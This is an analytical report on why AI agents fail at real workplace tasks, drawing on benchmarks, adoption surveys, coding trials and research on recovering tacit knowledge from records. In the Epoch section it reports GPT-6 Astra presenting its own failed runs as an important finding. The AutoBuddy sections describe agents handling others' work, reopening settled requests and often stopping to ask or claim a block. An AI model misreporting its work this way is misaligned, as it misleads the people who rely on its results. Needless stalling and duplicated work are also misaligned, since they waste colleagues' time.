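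With the experts' files, agents read the necessary evidence for 90.4 percent of the criteria and passed 76.7 percent. With everything the employee could see, those figures were 72.8 and 68.0 percent. Where they had read the evidence, agents passed about equally often, 82.7 percent with the experts' files and 84.2 percent with the full set. The extra files apparently lowered the pass rate mainly by making the right ones harder to find.

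Agents could have searched for longer, since Hua and Lian did not limit the number of steps and only three attempts in the whole experiment ran out of time. With the full set, agents opened files or records about 29 times per run on average. A new employee might also have stopped early, but Hua and Lian did not test people.

The experts' selections had gaps too. One expert's first selection for the response to the regulator left out an excerpt that all 14 of the task's criteria depended on, and the expert had to add it before the runs. Collins's laser builders similarly forgot to mention things that visitors needed to know. On another task, defending a validation study, agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, even though they found the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that would have helped the agents understand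 that evidence.

### Why the pass rate fell

A short calculation shows how much of the drop came from missing evidence. An agent can pass a criterion after reading the evidence, or pass without it by luck or by another route. So

pass rate = F × P₁ + (1 − F) × P₀

where F is the share of criteria for which the agent found the evidence, P₁ is its pass rate when it did, and P₀ is its pass rate when it didn't. The raw counts in WorkWorlds give these values:

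| | Everything the employee could see | Experts' files |
|---|---|---|
| Found the evidence (F) | 72.9% | 90.4% |
| Passed, having found it (P₁) | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Passed without it (P₀) | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Pass rate from the formula | 67.7% | 76.9% |

With the full set of files, the agents' pass rate works out to 0.729 × 0.842 + 0.271 × 0.232, or about 67.7 percent. If they had found the evidence as often as they did with the experts' files, and nothing else had changed, it would have been 0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.232, or about 78.3 percent. That is slightly higher than their actual pass rate with the experts' files, so the difference in how often they found the evidence is enough to explain the whole drop.

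This is only approximate. The counts leave out 38 cases where the logs don't show whether the agent read the evidence, and the published headline figures come from a statistical model, so they differ from the raw ones by a few tenths of a point. The calculation also assumes that agents would have used the evidence they missed as effectively as the evidence they found, but a document that is hard to find may also be hard to interpret. Because there were only eight tasks at one company, the true drop in the pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

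### Choosing between records

An agent can also open a relevant record and be misled by it. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional financial-technology company and asked agents about facts that none of its documents state. One question was what discount a customer is owed for poor service. The contract sets it at zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five points off for every month in which the customer had reported an urgent problem, up to fifteen. An agent has to find that promise and then count the months in the support records.

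The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, answered questions of this kind correctly in all twelve attempts. So a strong agent can find and apply an unwritten rule when somebody has stated it on a recorded call.

Two other questions were much harder. One required agents to work out which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. The other required them to work out which of two product roadmaps the company was using, by noticing that one had stopped changing. Twelve agents made a total of 72 attempts at these two questions, and only one was correct. The strongest agents searched less on these questions than on any others. They seem to have stopped once they found a plausible answer.

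By contrast, on ordinary questions whose rules are written down, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 out of 27 correctly when they could run code.

An employee would probably learn within weeks which roadmap is current. But Gruenbaum and colleagues did not check whether people could answer the questions from the records alone, so the score of one correct answer in 72 may be low partly because the clues are too faint for anyone to use.

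### Noticing work that nobody has assigned

In all these tests, somebody tells the agent what to do. In *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead takes over an employee's mail, chat, calendar and files on a given day and has to work out what the employee still needs to do. It then does each piece of work in a separate session. The test has 120 tasks across 44 employees, and the researchers ran it with 17 models.

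The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 95 percent of the tasks and earned 70 percent of the available credit. The weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed half of the tasks and earned 23 percent. Weak models failed mostly because they didn't notice the work, while the strongest models noticed nearly all of it and lost credit mostly through mistakes in doing it.

Agents also took on work that wasn't theirs. Of 1,663 such false alarms, 60 percent were requests that someone had already answered, and 28 percent were requests to a colleague. Grok 4.7 reopened 88 percent of the finished items it listed. This did not hurt its results on the graded tasks, but in a real office people would get second replies to questions settled days earlier.

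Every task still begins with a request, so the test does not show whether an agent would notice a problem that nobody had mentioned.

### Four kinds of failure

Most failures in these tests fall into four groups, although a single run can involve more than one. The table shows how each might happen if an agent tried to get the physiotherapist's scanner approved.

| Failure | In the scanner case | What might prevent it |
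|---|---|---|
| Not finding | The agent never opens the maintenance contract, which covers only one manufacturer | A longer or better search |
| Not asking | It finds nothing about who maintains scanners and submits the form anyway | Asking someone who knows |
| Misreading a colleague | The head of the workshop writes "let me think about it", and the agent records her approval | Experience of dealing with her |
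| Not reasoning well | It reads the contract and still orders from another manufacturer | A more capable model |

In WorkWorlds, when agents had the full set of files, their most common failure was not finding the evidence. In 175 of the 272 failures where the logs were clear, the agents had never read it.

Agents that don't ask for information can do odd things instead. In TheAgentCompany, one agent searched the chat system for the person it was supposed to question, couldn't find them, and gave another user that person's name. Agents can also ask too much. In AutoBuddy, GPT-6.1 Sol found 99 percent of the tasks, more than any other model, but ended 41 percent of those it attempted by asking a question or reporting that it was blocked. As a result, it came seventh overall.

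Whether that is a fault depends partly on the test. AutoBuddy gives an agent one session per task, so an agent that ends with a question never gets to act on the answer. An employee who asked the same question might get a reply in ten minutes. But questions take up other people's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a purchasing manager who has several agents and can answer only one question at a time. A missing specification may be in the records of earlier orders, so an agent can ask, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

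Agents sometimes misread colleagues in basic ways. In TheAgentCompany, an agent asked a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi, but the agent decided it had finished and never contacted her. That agent used an early model, but newer models make subtler mistakes of the same type. In AutoBuddy, a manager asked which computing jobs had failed and added that she still hadn't had anything "by email". GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the correct answer but sent it by chat.

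In another AutoBuddy case, one person made two requests on the same day: to send every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more, and to send those that were past due. GPT-6 Luna treated these as conflicting rules, asked which one applied and sent nothing. It could have followed both, but a careful new employee might have asked too.

Poor reasoning is easiest to identify when the agent has the information it needs. In WorkWorlds, agents with the full set of files failed 16 percent of the criteria for which they had read the evidence. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also set seven complex tasks on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, such as repairing a broken application, and no model completed more than one. The agents tended to assume the most common cause of a fault and often didn't check whether their repair had worked. These were models from 2025, and poor reasoning is the kind of failure most likely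 to become rarer as models improve.

Most of the agents' failures in these tests come from general weaknesses, such as poor search, that would hurt them at any hospital. Fewer come from not knowing something specific to one hospital, such as what the head of the workshop means by "let me think about it." This is partly because of how researchers design the tests.

### What the tests leave out

To grade a task, researchers need to know the right answer and be sure that an agent could reach it. Hua and Lian had two reviewers check that the employee's files contained enough evidence for every criterion, and filled the one gap the reviewers confirmed. Gruenbaum and colleagues require the evidence for every answer to be somewhere in the company's systems. These rules make the tests fair, but they exclude knowledge that nobody has recorded. WorkWorlds therefore measures how well agents find written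 material they have permission to read, which is only the first of the four things an outsider may lack.

TheAgentCompany comes closer to covering unwritten knowledge, because David Wong, a simulated colleague, can answer questions that the files don't. But somebody had to write down what Wong knows so that a model could play him. He also has no reason to delay or avoid answering, and his answers don't depend on who is asking.

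Office politics is mostly missing too, though *Trilemma* (2026) is an exception. In its simulated office, a manager needs to staff a project, and two data scientists each have a private reason not to work with a colleague named Bob. In one version, a third data scientist, Emily, is available, but she has had the same trouble with Bob for two years. The agents that represent the staff could solve the problem by assigning her to work with him, but they did so in only 4 of 80 runs. That suggests some tact, at least when the researchers have spelled out the grievance. In a real office, a newcomer might have to infer it from Emily's absence from Bob's meetings.

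Colleagues in these tests also have little shared history. AutoBuddy's company has six months of it, and PharmaCo stays fixed on a single date while the agent works. In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) object that most workplace tests build a company around a task and discard it when the task ends. Their simulator runs an online retailer continuously, and its agents hold permanent jobs and make decisions that affect later sales. They compare its market with studies of real markets, but that doesn't show that relations among the staff are realistic, and none of the agents has a ten-year history of doing favors for the others.

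Some of these omissions can make the tests harder than real work. A company can let its agent ask the same person a second question or keep notes from last month, while WorkWorlds gives the agent nobody to ask and AutoBuddy starts each day with an empty task list. Other tests, such as Trainee-Bench, measure whether agents improve with experience.

A simulated hospital could include the scanner case only if its designers put the chair's usual question about the head of the workshop into a file, a recorded meeting or a colleague's profile.

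## Is missing context the reason AI agents fail in real organizations?

Missing context causes some failures of AI agents in real organizations, but agents also do poor work when they have everything a capable outsider would need. Context here means the information about a task and its setting that an experienced employee would have. People often blame disappointing AI projects on the lack of it. If that were the main cause, most failures would disappear once somebody told the agent how the organization worked, and the evidence from real workplaces doesn't support so strong a claim.

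### The 95 percent figure

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) worked with Project NANDA, an MIT project on how AI agents can find and work with one another. In *The GenAI Divide*, they reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, and blamed tools that "do not retain feedback, adapt to context, or improve over time". Estrada (2025) covered the findings in *Fortune* that August under the headline claim that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots were failing, and many other outlets repeated the number.

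Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objected that the report offers no data for the figure. One chart does show where the figure comes from, but not how the researchers arrived at each percentage.

| Share of organizations that had | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
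| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95 percent includes every organization outside the bottom right-hand cell. Of every 100 organizations, 40 had never looked into a task-specific tool, 40 had looked but not run a pilot, 15 had run a pilot that didn't count as a success, and 5 had succeeded. Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that this means a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. Challapally and colleagues add to the confusion by describing the 5 percent as a share of organizations in one place, pilots in another and tools in a third.

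They counted a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit. Wiblin says the improvement had to come within six months. A tool that staff liked but that only broke even would have counted as a failure, as would one that gave wrong answers.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects. They describe the percentages in the chart as "directionally accurate". If the percentages come from the 52 organizations, as Wiblin believes, about ten had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. Even if the sample were random, three successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate from about 11 to 60 percent.

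Other surveys from the same year had very different results. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) cites an October Wharton report which found that 75 percent of enterprises were already getting a positive return. Fortune (2025) cites an S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42 percent of generative AI pilots. The results probably differ mostly because the surveys counted different things as success.

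### What the companies complained about

Even a reliable failure rate wouldn't show why projects failed. Challapally and colleagues asked executives and frontline users how often they ran into common barriers. The most common was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about output quality. The others were poor user experience, lack of executive support, and difficulty managing change. Missing context wasn't on the list, though the researchers argue that it explains the concerns about quality.

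A second chart lists four reasons users gave for not using AI for their most important work: the tools didn't learn from feedback, needed too much context each time, couldn't fit particular workflows, and broke down in unusual cases without adapting. All four are versions of the same explanation, that the tools don't learn, so the chart can't show whether learning mattered more than factors such as accuracy or price.

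The interviews are more informative. Missing context clearly limited how one corporate lawyer used ChatGPT. She used it for first drafts but not for sensitive contracts, because it didn't remember her clients' preferences or learn from her earlier edits. But she also avoided a specialized contract tool that her firm had spent $50,000 on, because its summaries were rigid and she couldn't steer it. The vendor said the tool used the same underlying technology as ChatGPT, so her problem with it was the product's design.

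Tools for summarizing calls or filling in standard documents tended to succeed, while tools that depended on a company's complex internal logic tended to stall, which fits the context explanation. But tools developed with outside vendors reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for tools built in-house. In-house teams usually know far more about their company than a vendor does, so we would expect them to do better if context were the main obstacle. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that companies that buy may differ from companies that build. Neither deployment rate fits easily with their chart, in which only a quarter of pilots succeed.

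*The GenAI Divide* calls the main obstacle a "learning gap", meaning that the tools don't learn. Fortune took the phrase to mean that people and organizations hadn't learned to use the tools. A company would buy software with a better memory if it accepted the first reading, but would train its staff if it accepted the second.

Many who repeat the claim also sell a remedy. *The GenAI Divide* recommends agents with lasting memory and names NANDA's own framework among the technologies that will help. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or commercializing AI agents. *Dodge the collision of lofty AI vision and failed integration*, a blog post from SAS, which sells data and AI software, repeats both the 95 percent figure and the learning gap. Sellers may be right about what their customers lack, but they have little reason to look for failures that their products wouldn't fix.

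### Adoption and profits

More recent figures come from larger surveys, but they are no better as evidence of causes. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, a share no higher than before. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports a similar result from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat across 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

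Three-quarters of US businesses don't use AI, so missing context can't have caused it to fail there. Among those that do, profits can stay flat even if the tools work. If every insurer saves the same amount on claims processing and competition forces them all to cut their premiums, policyholders get the benefit and the insurers' profit margins stay the same. A company may also save each employee half an hour a day without changing how many people it employs or how much it sells. Researchers have to examine the work an agent did to find out why it failed.

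### Developers in familiar code

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR with 16 software developers. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing on large projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Most who used AI chose the code editor Cursor with models from early 2025.

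The developers took 19 percent longer to finish a job when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. One developer said the AI behaved like a new contributor who didn't pick the right place to make a change. Another knew a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software. The model didn't have this information, and the developer found such context "very hard to give" it.

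These comments describe institution-specific tacit knowledge. A human newcomer would lack it too, which is one reason METR's contractors took so much longer than its maintainers. But comments are the trial's only evidence about missing context, while it includes measurements of the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. In recordings of tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Some of the bad suggestions must have come from missing context, and others would have been bad in any project.

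AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they had often done. Missing context could explain this, but the same thing would happen if the AI were equally good at every task, because experts have less to gain from help. On unfamiliar work, the AI could be very useful. One developer, setting up a feature for the first time, thought it had saved three hours. Another learned from it that the project already had a helpful test function, so the AI sometimes found things in the code that an insider didn't know about.

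The trial randomized access to AI, so it can show that AI caused the delay. Measuring how much of the delay came from missing context would have required a third group of tasks, in which the AI also received a maintainer's notes on the relevant code. If those tasks had gone as slowly as the other AI tasks, missing context wouldn't have been the problem, or at least not context that a maintainer could write down.

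The models in the trial are now far behind the best available. METR reported in February 2026 that developers were probably working faster with newer tools, but that the size of the gain was hard to estimate because some developers had become reluctant to do tasks without AI.

### Why maintainers rejected AI's code

In March 2026, METR published a study that examined finished work instead of time. Four maintainers of three well-known software projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automated tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

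The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68 percent of these, so METR treated a 68 percent approval rate as a score of 100. A model with a 34 percent approval rate would therefore score 50. Measured this way, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than their automatic test scores, and about half of the changes that had passed the tests weren't good enough to accept.

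The maintainers said they rejected changes mainly because the changes didn't fix the problem, broke other parts of the project, or were poor-quality code. Missing context most plausibly explains the last group, because it includes code that ignored a project's own standards. But that group also includes needlessly long code, which a good programmer would avoid anywhere. A change that doesn't fix the problem described in the request usually reflects weak reasoning, though the request may leave out something that insiders know.

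The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human changes, even though people who knew the projects had written or approved that code. So knowing an institution well didn't guarantee satisfying a particular reviewer. Some rejections that seem to show an agent's ignorance of a project's conventions may instead reflect one reviewer's taste.

Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. These projects are public and have written guidelines, so an agent in a private company would probably start with less context.

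### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI came closer to testing agents that had the necessary context. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new hire would get, and one attempt without human help. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

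*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to respond that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An employee's inside knowledge wouldn't have helped much there. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but didn't apply them well, and it produced a cluttered chart.

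By November the best score was higher, at an average of about 82 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

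If both leading models had the same materials, missing information can't explain the 17-point gap between them. They may have differed in their ability to use those materials.

Epoch's test did not compare the models with people working under the same conditions. A new hire with one attempt and nobody to ask might also have fallen short on most tasks, and a manager would have sent the work back with comments. The test is also small and covers one unusual employer. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Hong and colleagues say that staff now partly automate that work. The remaining tasks are therefore somewhat skewed toward ones that models still fail.

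### Freelance projects with a brief

The Remote Labor Index shows how often agents fail when they need little inside knowledge. It tests them on real freelance projects, each with the client's brief. A client who hires a stranger has to put most of what matters in the brief, so a good freelancer can do the job without having worked for that client before. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges rate its work at least as good as a professional's.

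*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test and reported a score of 2.5 percent for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

In October 2025, the best agent failed at more than 97 percent of projects that outsiders could do. If a company had tried it on similar work that month, its managers might have blamed the failures on the agent's ignorance of the company. Thirteen months later, a much better model could do many of these projects with no additional context.

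The difference between this 41.3 percent and the zero tasks that met Epoch's standard for employees may have causes other than context, because different people graded different work to different standards. Epoch, unlike the index, also drops tasks that models have mastered. A proper comparison would give the same agent the same kind of project twice, once from a client who wrote a full brief and once from a manager who assumed that everybody knew the background.

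### Telling the explanations apart

An organization can often work out why its own agent is failing, because each cause should respond to a different change.

| Other explanation | What would point to it rather than to missing context |
|---|---|
| Weak judgment | The agent still fails with a briefing that is enough for a skilled outsider |
| Unreliability | With the same complete briefing, it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others |
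| Permissions | It identifies the right file or system but can't open it |
| Poor integration | It reaches the right answer, but staff have to copy the answer into another program by hand |
| Staff incentives | Results improve when employees gain something from using it, though the agent is unchanged |
| Slow adoption | The few people who use it get good results |

A test for unreliability has to give the agent all the facts it needs. An agent that lacks a fact may guess, and guesses, like an unreliable agent's answers, are right on some attempts and wrong on others.

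Missing permissions are a borderline case of missing context. If a physiotherapist's agent can't open the hospital's maintenance contracts, it does lack context, but an administrator can fix that in a minute and the agent doesn't need to learn anything on the job. People who say that agents fail for lack of context often don't distinguish missing permissions from unwritten knowledge, which is much harder to supply.

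Staff incentives and slow adoption can make a capable agent look like a failure. A procurement executive told Challapally and colleagues that it was hard to justify buying a tool that helped a team work faster, because the effect on revenue or costs was too indirect to measure. They also found that large companies took nine months or longer to move from a pilot to full use, while the fastest mid-sized ones took about 90 days. Anyone who judged the large companies after six months would have recorded failures unrelated to what the agents knew.

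Causes can also combine, so that fixing one does little until somebody fixes the other. Suppose a hospital's agent handles 100 equipment requests under each of four conditions:

| | No briefing | Briefing from an experienced buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 40 approved | 55 approved |
| Stronger model | 60 approved | 85 approved |

The briefing alone adds 15 approvals and the stronger model alone adds 20, but together they add 45. The extra 10 requests needed both, perhaps because the briefing mentioned the maintenance contract and only the stronger model could infer what it meant for a particular scanner. Those 10 failures therefore can't be attributed to either missing context or lack of ability alone.

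None of these workplace studies compared all four conditions. WorkWorlds tested the effect of better context in a simulated company. Its agents failed almost a quarter of the criteria even when experts had picked out the files for them.

Two companies could also use the same table to sell different products. One could truthfully tell a hospital that already had the stronger model that adding context software produced 25 more approvals, and the other could tell a hospital that already had the briefing that switching to the stronger model produced 30 more. With both the stronger model and the briefing, 15 requests would still fail, some perhaps because the head of the workshop refused.

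## How much unwritten knowledge can be recovered from digital records?

Even when people never write down what they know, they leave traces of it in digital exhaust: the emails, chats, tickets, logs and file histories that work produces as a by-product. Nobody at the hospital has written a rule about consulting the head of the equipment workshop, but its computers may have recorded when people contacted her and when the committee approved or postponed their requests. Someone could work out the rule by comparing those dates.

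*Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a position paper that promotes its own system, lists places where traces of unwritten knowledge collect, including chat threads, voice notes, recorded calls and the margins of proposals. Nobody has measured how much of an institution's unwritten knowledge can be recovered from such records. The evidence concerns particular kinds of knowledge, such as the order in which people do things or the way a good tutor responds to a mistake.

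### From an event log to the path that work takes

Process mining reconstructs how work proceeds from the records in business software. It starts with an event log, a table in which each row records a case, an activity and a time. In this invented example, each case is one equipment request, and the log combines records from the hospital's purchasing system with the workshop's job list.

| Case | Activity | Time |
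|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ask workshop | March 3 |
| 102 | Submit | March 4 |
| 101 | Submit | March 6 |
| 101 | Approve | March 12 |
| 102 | Postpone | March 12 |
| 102 | Ask workshop | March 17 |
| 101 | Order | March 18 |
| 102 | Approve | April 9 |
| 102 | Order | April 10 |

Grouping the rows by case and sorting them by time gives the path each request took. Suppose the full log covers 50 requests that took four different paths.

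| Path | Requests |
|---|---|
| Ask workshop → submit → approve → order | 30 |
| Submit → postpone → ask workshop → approve → order | 12 |
| Submit → approve → order | 6 |
| Submit → postpone → postpone | 2 |

The official procedure is to submit a request, get approval and then order. Analysts call comparing a log with the official procedure "conformance checking." In this log, only 6 of the 50 requests followed the procedure exactly.

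The log also suggests why, since the committee approved all 30 requests from people who had asked the workshop first and postponed 14 of the other 20. An agent with this log could guess that it should contact the workshop before submitting a request, which is what the physiotherapist needed to know. The six exceptions may have been for things that need no maintenance, such as desks. A column for equipment type would show whether they were.

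Most process-mining software draws a diagram with an arrow wherever one activity directly followed another. As van der Aalst explains in *Process Mining*, such diagrams can suggest repetitions that never happened. In the hospital's diagram, arrows would lead from asking the workshop to submitting, then to postponing, and then back to asking the workshop, forming a loop that no request went around. Other methods can show that two steps may come in either order.

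According to van der Aalst, about 20 percent of the paths through a process often account for 80 percent of the cases. The remaining cases matter because they often include most of the delays and rule-breaking, but the log has few examples of each of their paths.

Real logs are also harder to interpret than this one. *RapidProM* (2017) compares a log with an official model of the process. The payment step matched the model in 49,976 cases but was missing in 20,534 where the model required it. The counts alone don't show whether people failed to pay, the system failed to record the payment or the model was wrong. *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines a real purchasing log in which the most common path began with the purchase order, with no internal request recorded before it. Nobody had established which cases broke the rules, so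 the researchers could only judge for themselves whether their results made sense.

Departures from the expected path can be good or bad. *Business Process Deviance Mining* (Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) counts cases that beat their targets as deviant, along with cases that miss them.

Language models can extend process mining to ordinary prose. *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026) trains them to turn written descriptions into event logs, which experts have often had to compile by hand. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) starts from a log of work on a software project and splits it into eight roles. A model then describes how people in each role work, and the researchers build agents from the descriptions.

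### Learning habits from transcripts

Event logs show what people did and when, but transcripts show much more about how they did it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who provided chat support for a business software company. Starting in 2020, some of them got an AI tool that suggested replies. The tool's developers had further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past support chats labeled by outcome, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. Top performers tend, for example, to ask more questions before offering a solution, and nobody had to explain to the model when to do that.

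Workers with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30 percent more. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no tool. New hires who had the tool from the start reached about 2.5 resolved chats an hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The most skilled workers were no more productive with the tool, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

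We would expect this result if the tool passed on the habits of the best workers, since they had the least to learn from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found signs that less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones. During outages, people who had used the tool for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, so they seem to have learned some of these habits themselves.

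But the study didn't compare the tool with an equally capable assistant that had never seen the top performers' chats. The tool also gave workers links to the company's technical documents, so some of the gain may have come from finding written information faster. Managers decided when each worker got access, although the researchers found similar gains when they allowed for this.

A newer study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomized experiment with customer-support staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An AI assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions made chats faster and raised customers' ratings, and weaker workers again gained most. However, it didn't significantly change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the best workers' service got worse. The choice of measure therefore matters, because an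 assistant can make novices seem more helpful to customers without making them better at solving problems.

Learning from transcripts also requires many examples. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on about 3 million chats, but the tool still made no suggestions on topics with too few examples. The records of a committee that has considered 50 equipment requests would give a tool far less to learn from.

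### Describing what experts do

A model can pass on a habit that no one has described. Descriptions are still useful because people can check them and teach from them, but experts find them hard to provide. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) recall the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with experts and had limited commercial success. Some newer projects still rely on what experts can say. For example, *Expert Mind* (2026) proposes preserving energy-industry experts' knowledge by interviewing them and recording them as they think aloud.

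In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave 320 short conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each conversation includes a child's math mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. They asked the model to use these examples to describe how the experts think. It wrote an eight-step guide, with steps such as acknowledging the child's effort and asking probing questions. Cho and colleagues compared this guide with a three-step one that other researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

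In one test, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes and graded the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human they were. Replies written with the model's guide scored 0.246 points higher on average than those written with the interview-based guide. In another test, people who had never tutored math wrote replies after reading one of the guides or neither, and the model graded these replies only on how useful and caring they were. People with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts, those who read the interview-based guide scored 0.43 points below, and those who read the model's guide scored 0.09 points above.

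These results don't fully support the claim in the paper's title. The model's guide had its clearest advantage in caring, and its advantage in usefulness wasn't statistically significant in either test. The comparison may also partly measure which guide is easier to follow. The interview-based guide has tutors choose from long lists of strategies and intentions, in which encouragement is only one option. The model's guide has them begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which a beginner can do immediately.

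General tips from a college website scored about as well overall as the model's guide, although the guide led to more useful replies. GPT-4o's replies using its own guide also scored higher than the experts' actual replies, so the grades may reflect friendliness more than skill. Experienced tutors who graded a sample mostly agreed with the model's grades, but less on usefulness than on caring.

Still, the model picked out something in the experts' replies that hadn't stood out in the interviews. An expert could easily have said "praise the effort first" if asked the right question. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, which goes unsaid because nobody thinks to say it. The study is weaker evidence that models can describe skills that experts can't put into words.

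### Questioning employees

An agent can also ask people about what it can't find in the records. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested this in simulated companies of 20, 75 and 200 employees. In each company, one employee knew everything about a data table, including what each column meant, and pieces of that knowledge had spread to colleagues much as an infection does. The agent began by questioning a randomly chosen junior employee. After each answer, it updated its description of the table, looked for gaps, and either asked another question or moved on to someone else, often a person the employee had mentioned.

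The agent achieved "full-knowledge recall" in 820 of 864 runs, or 94.9 percent. It often did so without talking to the one employee who knew everything. In companies with 200 employees, it reached that person only 14 percent of the time.

Full recall here only means that the agent's final description mentions every column, even if it explains them incorrectly. The agent also knew the columns from the start. A model that compared the descriptions with the originals rated them 4.37 out of 5 on average for faithfulness but 2.65 for coherence.

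The simulated employees also made the task easier. As in TheAgentCompany, each was a language model working from written notes, so the researchers had already put all the knowledge into words. The notes also covered some of what each employee's contacts knew. Real employees may misremember, not realize that a fact matters, or worry that answering will make them easier to replace.

Employees also have other work to do. In the companies with 200 employees, the agent contacted people about 36 times per run. At ten minutes each, documenting one table would take about six hours of staff time. The researchers have started a trial with real employees at their own company, but report only that the early results are encouraging.

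### What records can and cannot supply

Private files are the easiest to supply of the four things an outsider may lack, since an agent needs only access and a good enough search. Knowledge that people can explain but haven't documented may already be in a chat, for example where someone told a colleague to talk to the head of the workshop first. If it isn't there, the agent has to ask someone.

Records can also partly replace experience that is hard to put into words. Suppose the head of the workshop has answered 20 emailed requests with "let me think about it", and 17 of them went no further. An agent could learn that the phrase usually means no, even if it has never dealt with her. It would still struggle to recognize the three exceptions if colleagues identify them by her tone of voice.

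An agent can't gain standing with colleagues by reading files, but records may show who has it. If the head of the workshop always answers the deputy director, the agent can ask the deputy director to speak to the workshop head. The agent still needs some judgment about whom to bother. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent that treated an executive as someone who should respond to routine requests.

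### Missing and misleading records

Conversations often leave no digital record. Suppose people at the hospital walked over to the workshop instead of sending it a request. The log would no longer include that step, and 36 of the 50 requests would seem to follow the official procedure exactly, raising apparent compliance from 12 to 72 percent. The log would show the other 14 as postponed, with no visible reason. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a log is only a partial view of the real process, and uses language models to add what experts know about the process.

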